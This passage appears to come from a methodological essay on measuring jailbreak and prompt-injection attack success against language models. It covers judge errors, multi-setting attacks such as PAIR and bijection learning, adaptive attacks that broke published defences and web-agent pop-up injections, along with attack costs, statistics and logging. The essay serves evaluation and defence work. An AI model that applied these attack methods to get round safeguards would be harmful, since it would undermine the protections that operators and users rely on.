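If a judge's verdict can end the search, it also affects which replies can be scored later. Suppose the target model's second reply only repeats the request, but its seventh would have answered it. If a lenient judge passes the second reply, the search ends there. A stricter judge that scores the saved replies afterwards will record a failure, although the attack would have succeeded with five more attempts. To compare judges fairly, the evaluator should run all K attempts on every goal and apply the stopping rules afterwards. This is possible only when later attempts don't depend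 on earlier verdicts.

### How false positives accumulate

If a judge has a false-positive rate of f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failures is

1 − (1 − f)^K

A judge with a 2% false-positive rate looks very accurate on single replies, but over 100 refusals it has an 87% chance of recording at least one success. A model that refused every attempt would therefore get a best-of-100 attack success rate of about 87%. Nguyen and colleagues give a milder example, in which a 1% false-positive rate over 50 attempts produces false successes on 39.5% of goals.

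Missed successes matter less as K grows. If ten of the 100 replies are real successes and the judge misses 30% of them at random, it is almost certain to catch at least one. So a judge whose two kinds of error cancel on single replies will tend to overstate a best-of-K rate.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If a judge misreads every refusal of one request and none of another, the false successes affect fewer goals than the formula predicts. But repeated sampling can produce more of the strange replies that confuse judges. Huang and colleagues found that their judge passed some replies containing nothing except special tokens, which they had to filter out. In the 100-reply experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the keyword check went from passing none of the requests to passing all of them, partly because incoherent text happened to include words from the request.

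Whether a judge's false positives matter depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic used its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to judge whether prompt injections in a web browser succeeded, and said that the model may produce false positives but almost never misses a real success. The company calls the results a conservative estimate of robustness, which is reasonable for a developer checking whether its own product is safe. The same judge could mislead a comparison of two attacks, because an attack that produced more attempts or stranger replies would have more false successes.

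Making the judge accurate enough is difficult. To keep false successes below 5% of goals with 100 attempts per goal, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 2,000. An evaluator would need to check nearly 6,000 replies from failed attempts, without finding one the judge had marked as a success, to be confident the rate is that low.

Having a person read only the replies that the judge passed takes much less work. A best-of-K rate needs only one real success per goal, so the person can read the passed replies for each goal in order and stop at the first real success. For 200 goals, this may take little more than 200 readings, unless the judge wrongly passes many replies. The result will still miss any goal on which the judge rejected every real success.

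### Attacks with many settings

The K attempts need not use the same version of an attack. PAIR has three sets of instructions for the model that rewrites the prompt, and other attacks have dozens of settings. Researchers often publish only the result for the best version. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured how many goals this leaves out.

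They used 100 HarmBench requests and three small open-weight models. For PAIR, they tried each set of instructions with up to three rounds of rewriting. They also tested 36 combinations of settings for bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples and then asks the harmful question in that code. The table compares the success rate of the best single setting with the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. The PAIR figures are for three rounds.

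| Attack and target | Best single setting | At least one setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

The results show that a defender who blocked only the best setting would leave some requests exposed to the others. But trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, and Maple and colleagues did not run the best setting 36 times for comparison. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of varying the settings with the effect of making more attempts.

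Their PAIR results allow a rough comparison between varying the instructions and refining the prompt, with equal numbers of attempts. Against Mistral-7B, one round with each of the three sets of instructions succeeded on 48% of requests. Three rounds with the best set succeeded on 69%, and three rounds with an average set on 59%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the corresponding rates were 66%, 75% and 67%. An attacker with only three attempts would have done at least as well by keeping one set of instructions and refining the prompt. Using several sets might help with more attempts, once refining has stopped working.

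Maple and colleagues also propose a measure of how unrepresentative the best setting is:

(best rate − average rate) / best rate

For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the average over the 36 settings is 15.9%, so the measure is (81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.80. A setting chosen at random is therefore unlikely to reach 81%. But the value depends on which settings the researchers included. Fifteen of the 36 never succeeded, and excluding them would raise the average to 27.3% and lower the measure to 0.66 without changing the attack. An attacker who knows which settings work has no reason to use the others.

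Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers use "Top-1" both for the success rate of the single best prompt and for the share of goals on which any prompt worked. For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the equivalent rates would be 17% and 43%, respectively. Researchers should state which one they are reporting.

For an attack with many settings, the most useful result is a curve of success rate against budget that counts every attempt with every setting. The evaluator should fix the order of the settings in advance and plot a second curve for the same number of attempts using only the best setting. The gap between the curves at each budget shows how much an attacker gains by switching settings.

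## Testing a defence: the strongest attacker and the attacker with a budget

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) showed that researchers working on image classifiers had often judged defences to be strong because they had tested them with weak attacks.

### Weak attacks and hidden weaknesses

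A classifier's true risk is the damage that the worst permitted change to each image would do, averaged over the images. Nobody can search every possible change, so researchers measure the damage that one particular attack does. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity = true risk − measured risk

No attack can do more damage than the worst permitted change, so the measured risk can understate the true risk but can't exceed it. If an attacker could in principle get 90% of images misclassified and the tester's attack achieves only 25%, the gap, called obscurity, is 65 percentage points.

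Researchers can unintentionally design a defence that hides a model's weaknesses without removing them. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so they tend to fail if a defence adds randomness or a step with no usable gradient. The images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who doesn't rely on gradients may find them. To help retest five defences, Uesato and colleagues used such an attack, which makes small random changes to an image and compares the model's scores.

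| Defence | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | Below 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Randomness | 36% | Below 1% |
| Steps with no gradient | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | Just under 47% |

Only adversarial training held up. In this method, developers train the model on attacks that they keep recomputing as it learns.

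Uesato and colleagues suggest that testers ask, before running an attack, whether it would find the model's weaknesses if there were any. Testers can often answer this by thinking about how the defence works. For example, a common test took images that fooled the undefended model and tried them on the defended one. One model lost almost no accuracy on this test, although a direct attack could fool it on every image. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* observed that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences.

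### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a different paper from the Gmail study, argue that researchers repeated the mistake with language models. Papers proposing defences usually tried a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack with little computing power and no changes to suit the defence. The researchers retested 12 defences of four kinds:

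- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to keep the model on the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Training defences teach the model to resist by showing it examples of attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check and look for signs that the untrusted text has disturbed it.

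They used four kinds of adaptive attack. All of them propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them.

- Gradient search used GCG, against one defence only.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- Evolutionary search had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
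- In a public contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the methods they thought most promising for each defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed attack to above 95% with evolutionary search. The rate was lower against the filter PIGuard, at 71%. Against MELON, a secret-knowledge defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% when the attacking model was given a description of how it worked.

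The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's earlier success. It comes from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. The table shows some of the results for two ordinary models. The query counts are medians and exclude scenarios in which the search failed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Queries |
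|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. It therefore couldn't have shown whether any of these defences helped.

Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but it made the search succeed much less often on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce a high success rate there too. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because they ran one search per scenario and results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard's protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

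The researchers also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would inevitably fail in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, but without them the results don't show that every defence fails.

The contest and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares the combined results of many contestants with a single run of a program. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

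### Newer tests of agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look at screenshots of web pages. The attacker controls a pop-up that resembles an ordinary notice but leads to a harmful page or download. In the fixed attack, every defence faced the same pop-ups. In the adaptive attack, a language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The researchers then ran each chosen page three more times so that one lucky success couldn't decide the result.

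The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal. The screen agent receives only the screenshot, while the browser agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and links.

| Defence | Browser agent: fixed | Browser agent: adaptive | Screen agent: fixed | Screen agent: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
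| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, which classifies whole pages | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

Adapting the attack made a large difference against SnapGuard, but many of the defences had already failed against the fixed attack. Across all 11 defences for the browser agent, adaptation raised the attack's average success rate from 81% to 92%. A reader who saw only the 92% might greatly overestimate the effect of adaptation.

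Results also depend heavily on which fixed attack is used. Several of these defences cut attack success to nearly zero against an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly. Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own pop-ups, and attack success against it fell to zero. But the retrained version raised false alarms on 77% of harmless pop-up pages with the browser agent, and the researchers didn't run a new adaptive search against it.

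*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for text-based agents, using the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each defence. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

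Adapting may account for only part of these gaps, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of adapting from the effect of choosing easier cases.

The same paper proposes a new defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's task. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it an average of 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, which is consistent with seven and nine successes in 240 tests per model (six attacks on each of 40 cases). But Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that an attacker can use any attack and needs only one to succeed. If every success was on a different case, an attacker who tried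 all six would have succeeded on 17.5% of cases on one model and 22.5% on the other. A defence paper should report the share of cases on which at least one attack worked, as well as the success rate of each attack.

### Should testers limit the attacker's computing power?

All this work supports letting the attacker adapt. How much the attacker should be able to spend is more controversial. The argument of Nasr and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

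1. A defence has to withstand attackers who know how it works and design their attack around it.
2. The purpose of the test is to find out whether the defence works, not how hard it is to break.
3. Anyone can obtain ordinary computing power. Needing a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours is nothing like needing more computation than current technology can deliver, which is what protects a good cipher.
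4. A defence that falls to a day of ordinary computing is therefore not secure, and testers shouldn't restrict the attacker to less.

Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measure attacks in FLOPs, reach a different conclusion:

1. Conventional security judges a system by the work needed to break it, even when the attacker knows the design.
2. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that bring in more than they cost.
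3. A defender can therefore deter them by making attacks expensive, even if an attacker who kept going would eventually succeed.
4. Testers should therefore report how much work an attack takes, and defenders should aim to raise that cost rather than achieve perfect robustness.

The two groups agree that the attacker knows the defence's design. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite the 12 broken defences as evidence that weak tests overstate security. Nasr and colleagues accept cryptography, so they do not reject every defence that relies on being computationally hard to break. The two groups disagree about defences that take enough computation to break to deter some attackers, but are well within reach of others.

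Whether to test against the strongest attacker or one with a budget depends on the decision. Someone who claims that a new method stops prompt injection is making a claim about all attacks, so any successful attack refutes it, however many resources it required. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle $50 refunds only needs to know whether anyone could profit from attacking the agent, and it can't learn that from the success rate of an attacker with unlimited computing power.

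The same people can hold both views. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that most defences make attacks harder and more expensive without ruling them out. Seven of them also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Every test has a limit. The evolutionary search stopped at 800 queries, and most runs levelled off after 100 to 200. Several fresh searches might have done better than one long one, so the levelling off doesn't mean the attacker had run out of options. A tester can serve both purposes by plotting success well beyond the budget of any expected attacker and including fresh starts in the total. The company can then read off the success rate at its attacker's budget, while a researcher can look at the far end of the curve.

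### One-time and repeated costs

The argument from deterrence has a weak point, which is that an attacker may have to pay the cost only once. If finding an attack costs F, each use costs v, and the attacker succeeds n times, then

cost per success = F / n + v

Suppose an attacker rents eight graphics processors for 24 hours at $3 an hour each, so F is $576, and each success is worth $20. The table shows how many successes the attacker needs to make a profit.

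| Cost of finding the attack | Cost of each use | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| $576 | $0 | 29 |
| $5,760 | $0 | 289 |
| $576 | $15 | 116 |
| $576 | $25 | Never profitable |

Making the attack ten times as expensive to find only means that the attacker needs ten times as many victims to break even. Raising the cost of each use above $20 makes the attack unprofitable however many victims there are. If each use gets an account banned, that cost includes the price of a replacement account.

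Shi and colleagues say they are mainly concerned about attacks that someone can build cheaply and use on many people at once. An attack built for one system can also work on others. Zhang and colleagues took the pages they had prepared against one agent and tried them on two others without further search. On average, the pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of agent. These pages had nearly always worked on the original agent, but an attacker would also reuse the ones that worked.

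In the transfer test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%, so more computation on the small surrogate model helped little.

Sharing reduces the cost further, because someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum doesn't have to spend anything to find it. Automation also reduces the cost, because people can write a program once instead of repeating skilled work. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Cost estimates that assumed a specialist would have to do this by hand may now be too high.

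Boreiko and colleagues considered a filter that would use the target model to score how natural a prompt looks. An attacker would have to run the model on every candidate prompt, which would slow the search and might make the model seem more robust. The researchers warn that this could be "obfuscated security", with the weaknesses still present but requiring more computation to find. This was one of their main reasons for using simple word-pair counts, which attackers can check with almost no computation. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the model-based filter might increase the model's obscurity without reducing its true risk, and a faster attack would remove the protection.

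### When a claim about cost is justified

A claim about the budget needed to break a system is well supported only if the tester looked for the adaptive attack that needs the smallest budget, because any particular attack gives only an upper limit. In the earlier FLOP measurements, GCG never reached a 50% success rate on Qwen3-4B within ten steps, but simple templates reached it with little computation. A tester who had tried only GCG would have greatly overestimated the computation an attacker needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no attacks adapted to a defence, so their figures are better suited to comparing models under the same attacks than to estimating how much computation it takes to break one.

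The tester must also show that the attacker can't spread the cost of a search over many uses. This is easiest to show when every target needs a new search, or when the attacker needs the jailbreak to work only once. A provider can also keep the attacker from spreading the cost by finding and blocking each jailbreak quickly, which forces the attacker to pay for another search. But the provider would need evidence of how long jailbreaks keep working, and someone would have to test the fixes.

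Such a test isn't always possible. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

### Expert hours

UK AISI often reports the effort an attack requires as the time its specialists take to break a model's safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

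These hours cover only the one-time work of finding a jailbreak, and they depend about as much on the type of request as on the model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this kind of testing, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few dangerous areas, so a figure for biology is weak evidence about the rest of a model's safeguards.

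The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent timing. It reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, probably in the GPT-5.5 test. Against another system, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions. If the six hours are counted from the start of the test, they leave out any earlier work on building such tools.

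AISI's testers may also have help that an outsider lacks. For a test of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some safeguards so the testers could test others separately. The team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI. An equally skilled outsider without this help would probably need longer, but many outsiders can try at the same time, and only one has to succeed and publish the result.

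A single timing is also weak evidence, because luck affects how soon anyone finds a jailbreak. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and the testers have the same small chance of success in every minute. The chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + r)

Two equally secure models would therefore differ by a factor of two or more 67% of the time, and by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. A 40-fold difference would be reasonable evidence of a real improvement even from one timing per model, but a twofold difference would mean almost nothing. (Real testers learn as they go, which probably makes their times less erratic than this.)

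Differences between testers add to the uncertainty. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter than without it on five of six models. A filter that blocks suspicious text shouldn't make an agent easier to attack, so the two challenges probably attracted different people or different amounts of effort.

AI companies tend to report other quantities. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, for automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, in addition to testing by experts and outsiders. The total measures the company's effort but not how much computing time an attacker would need, because a search of that size could find its first jailbreak after an hour or after years of GPU time.

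OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those tests, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how long it would take to find a jailbreak outside the set. OpenAI also bases its claim of greater robustness on continued internal and external attempts to break the model, which are better evidence of how long that would take if the testers can adapt their attacks.

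A report that nobody has found a serious jailbreak should also state how long the testers searched. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. The meaning of that statement depends on the search time and on what the testers would have counted as critical. The definition had already caused a dispute in June. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Testers who report hours should therefore decide in advance which result will end the timed search.

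## Checking a reported result: a worked example

Suppose a paper introduces a jailbreak that succeeds on 92% of 100 harmful requests, while an older attack, the baseline, succeeds on 61%. The example is invented, but real papers contain the faults it illustrates.

### Two faults behind the headline

The checker starts with the number of attempts, which takes only a careful reading of the methods to find. The new attack had up to 50 attempts at each goal and the baseline had one. A 5% chance of success per attempt would give about 92% over 50 attempts, so the checker can't tell from these figures which attack is better.

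Any reply without a refusal phrase also counted as a success. Rescoring the saved replies with a better judge would not fix this. The new attack stopped at its first such reply, so there are no later ones to score, and the baseline never made its other 49 attempts. The checker therefore has to rerun both attacks with a judge whose verdicts they have compared with human labels.

| Invented results | New attack | Baseline |
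|---|---|---|
| As published | 92% (50 attempts) | 61% (1 attempt) |
| Refusal phrases, 50 attempts each | 92% | 96% |
| Validated judge, 50 attempts each | 70% | 74% |
| Validated judge, 1 attempt each | 21% | 38% |

With the validated judge and a limit of 50 attempts, the new attack averages 20 target calls per goal and the baseline averages 12. Dividing each average by that attack's success rate gives 28.6 calls per success for the new attack and 16.2 for the baseline.

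The baseline averaged 12 calls over 100 goals, or 1,200 calls in total. That is too few for it to have used all 50 calls on each of the 26 goals it failed, which would have taken 1,300. The log shows that it gives up after 20 identical refusals in a row, which happened on 16 of those goals. If it had continued to 50 calls on those 16 and still failed, it would have averaged 16.8 calls per goal, or 22.7 per success. Giving up early therefore accounts for more than half of the difference in calls between the two attacks, and the new attack could adopt the same rule. The remaining gap of 3.2 calls per goal could plausibly be chance.

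### Which conclusions survive

The claim that the new attack is stronger doesn't survive for any of these attackers:

- Someone who can send only one message should use the baseline, which succeeds on 38% of goals compared with 21%.
- Someone who wants one particular answer and can make 50 calls has no clear reason to prefer either attack on success rate alone.
- Someone who wants as many answers as possible should use the baseline as it stands. At these rates, 1,000 calls would produce about 62 successes with the baseline and 35 with the new attack.
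- Someone with 100 calls per goal could try both attacks, which together succeed on 84 goals. But the baseline might do equally well with all 100 calls, and the checker hasn't tested that.

The company that runs the model still has a problem, because each attack gets real answers to at least 70% of the requests. The new attack also succeeded on ten goals that the baseline missed, so it may be worth adding to a set of tests.

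### How much could be chance?

Even a perfect judge gives only an estimate, because a different set of goals would have produced a different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For a success rate p on n goals, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 30 successes on 50 goals, this gives about 46% to 72%. In the invented check, 70 successes out of 100 give 60% to 78%, and 74 give 65% to 82%.

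Many researchers use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works well for mid-range success rates but fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 goals, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simpler formula, which is reasonable for tests with thousands of questions. Jailbreak tests often have 50 to 200 goals, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice.

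Making more attempts per request is no substitute for testing more requests. Replies to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so fifty replies to each of 100 requests provide less information than 5,000 independent observations. If the requests' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller's formula gives the estimated average one-shot rate a standard error, a measure of its typical error, of about 2.9 percentage points. Treating the replies as independent would give 0.7 percentage points.

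Related goals cause a similar problem. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test. A jailbreak test with 24 requests for bomb-making instructions likewise has fewer independent goals than total goals.

Researchers rarely do these calculations. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on language-model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their attack success rates. That 10% included papers with simple accuracy measures, and methods that allow for chance variation were even rarer.

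### Comparing attacks goal by goal

When two attacks are tested on the same goals, comparing only their total successes discards information. Suppose attack P succeeds on 60 of 100 goals and attack Q on 70. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Both succeed | Only P | Only Q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Case 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

McNemar's test ignores the goals on which the attacks agree and computes how often a fair coin would split the remaining goals at least this unevenly, in either direction. In case 1, a coin would produce a split as uneven as 10–0 about 0.2% of the time, so Q is very probably better. In case 2, it would produce a split at least as uneven as 30–20 about 20% of the time, so the evidence that Q is better is weak. The 60% and 70% figures alone don't distinguish the two cases.

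In this invented example, both attacks succeeded on 60 goals, only the new attack on 10, only the baseline on 14, and neither on 16. If a fair coin decided which attack succeeded on each of the 24 goals where only one did, the split would be at least this uneven 54% of the time. The baseline leads by four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points behind to 14 ahead. If the true difference were four points, and exactly one attack succeeded on the same share of other goals, a test would need about 1,200 goals to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

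*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) applies this test to two versions of the same 100 attack prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first version succeeded 52 times and the second 28 times. The paired test gives a p-value of three in a million, which is consistent with 26 prompts succeeding only in the first version and 2 only in the second. An unpaired test would give about five in 10,000. Both are convincing evidence of a difference here, but if the difference were smaller, the choice of test could change the conclusion.

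### An interval around a success-budget curve

Resampling goals, a method called the bootstrap, gives an interval at every budget:

1. For each goal, record the call on which each attack first succeeded, or that it never did.
2. Draw 100 goals at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some goals will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recalculate both curves, and the gap between them, using the drawn goals.
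4. Repeat this 2,000 times. At each budget, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

In the five-goal example at the start, with a budget of five calls, the original success rates are 60% for attack X and 40% for attack Y. If drawing five goals with replacement gives goals 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, both rates are 20%. Using the same draw for both attacks keeps the comparison paired. If some goals are closely related, the evaluator should draw whole groups of related goals instead of single goals.

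He and colleagues used 2,000 resamples to put intervals around their curves for two models. The curves kept their general shapes, but some attacks' intervals overlapped at particular budgets, and they warn against ranking attacks by small gaps. The intervals leave out variation from rerunning the attacks, randomness in the target's outputs, and disagreement between judges.

Like the simpler formula, the bootstrap is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack never succeeded within two calls, every resample will also give 0% at that budget, so the evaluator should use the Wilson interval there. Each interval also applies to only one budget. Someone who looks through 50 budgets for a significant gap has a good chance of finding one by luck, so it is better to choose the important budgets beforehand.

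The evaluator has to repeat the whole attack to measure the variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a control that compares two samples from the same model. An evaluator could similarly run the baseline twice and use the difference as a measure of noise.

### What to log

The checker could explain the baseline's impossible average only because the log recorded why each search stopped. The table uses invented entries to show what to save for every attempt.

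| Record | Example | What others can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and attempt number | Goal 17, attempt 4 | Best-of-K rates and paired comparisons |
| Prompt and full reply | Saved with restricted access | Scores from another judge |
| Judge's input, instructions, score and threshold | 0.375, with success above 0.5 | The effect of a stricter or looser threshold |
| Calls so far | Target 4, attacker's model 6, judge 4 | Success at other budgets |
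| Tokens for each call | 310 in, 212 out | Computation, and cost at new prices |
| Start and end time | 14:02:11 to 14:02:15 | Success by a deadline |
| Stopping event | None, attack continues | Whether a verdict, a limit, an error or the attack's own rule ended the search |

The evaluator should also record the model versions, settings, hardware, account type and active safeguards. If the replies are dangerous to publish, the authors can publish the scores and counts and let reviewers read the replies under supervision.

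Failed calls belong in the log too, because without them a crash can look like a refusal. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which tool errors caused more than half of an agent's failures. They want logs to include the grader's input, instructions and decision, because grading can also be wrong. In one test, a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

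### Faults that later analysis can't repair

With a complete log, others can change the judge's threshold, convert calls into money, add intervals or remove goals that were never harmful. Some faults require a new experiment:

- The baseline never received the attempts that the new attack had.
- A lenient judge ended the search early, or steered an adaptive attack towards useless replies.
- The authors kept only totals, so nobody can rescore the replies or pair the goals.
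- The authors tuned the attack on the same goals they used for the final result.
- The test of a defence used only attacks that ignored it.

A new experiment may also be impossible if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They found that authors often define the success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the published code.

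### A checklist for authors and reviewers

| Question | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker, and what can they access and spend? | A test of an attacker who doesn't exist |
| Would each "success" give that attacker what they want? | Counting useless replies |
| How often do the unchanged requests succeed with the same number of attempts? | Harmless goals, or credit for mere repetition |
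| Have people checked the judge on every attack and target? | A judge that favours one attack |
| Did every attack get the same number of attempts? | Comparing best-of-50 with one-shot |
| Did the older attacks get the same surrogates and tuning? | Crediting an algorithm with the benefit of extra resources |
| Does the curve extend past the expected budget? | A ranking that holds at only one budget |
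| Does the cost use the attacker's scarcest resource and include failures? | An attack that is cheap only on paper |
| How many queries did the system flag or refuse? | An attack that would lose its account |
| What ended each search? | Searches that stopped too early |
| Did the authors choose the settings on other goals? | Tuning on the test |
| Did attacks on a defence adapt to it? | A defence that only stops old attacks |
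| How wide are the intervals, and did the authors pair the goals? | Mistaking chance for progress |
| Can an outsider recalculate the headline from the log? | Mistakes that nobody else can find |

### How this compares with published advice

The closest published equivalent to this checklist is the minimum record that Nguyen and colleagues propose, which covers most of these questions. They also ask authors to state whether an average gives equal weight to every request or to every category of harm. Their standard is hard to meet. Even in their own study, they did not document repeated runs of the whole experiment or a saved history of attempts for each request, and they make no claims of statistical significance. Maple and colleagues add, as a minimum standard for attacks with adjustable settings, that authors should report success across all the settings they tried. The checklist goes further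 than either on flagged queries and adaptive attacks.

Official guidance mostly concerns ordinary benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. Much of its advice still applies, including keeping separate logs for the tested model and the judge, checking the judge's ratings against human ratings, and reporting uncertainty. It doesn't explain how to compare attacks with different budgets.

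The same guidance suggests, as a rough starting point, reserving 20–30% of the items for the final result and using most of the rest for tuning. With 100 goals, that could leave only 25 for the final test, where 15 successes would give an interval from 41% to 77%. Keeping tuning separate is sound advice, but an attack evaluation that follows it needs many more goals than usual.

The US standards agency, NIST, has published a draft on automated benchmarks for comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. It expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A separate NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) uses statistical models to estimate each benchmark item's difficulty. An evaluator of attacks could use a similar model to separate hard goals from weak attacks, provided the log contains a result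 for every goal.
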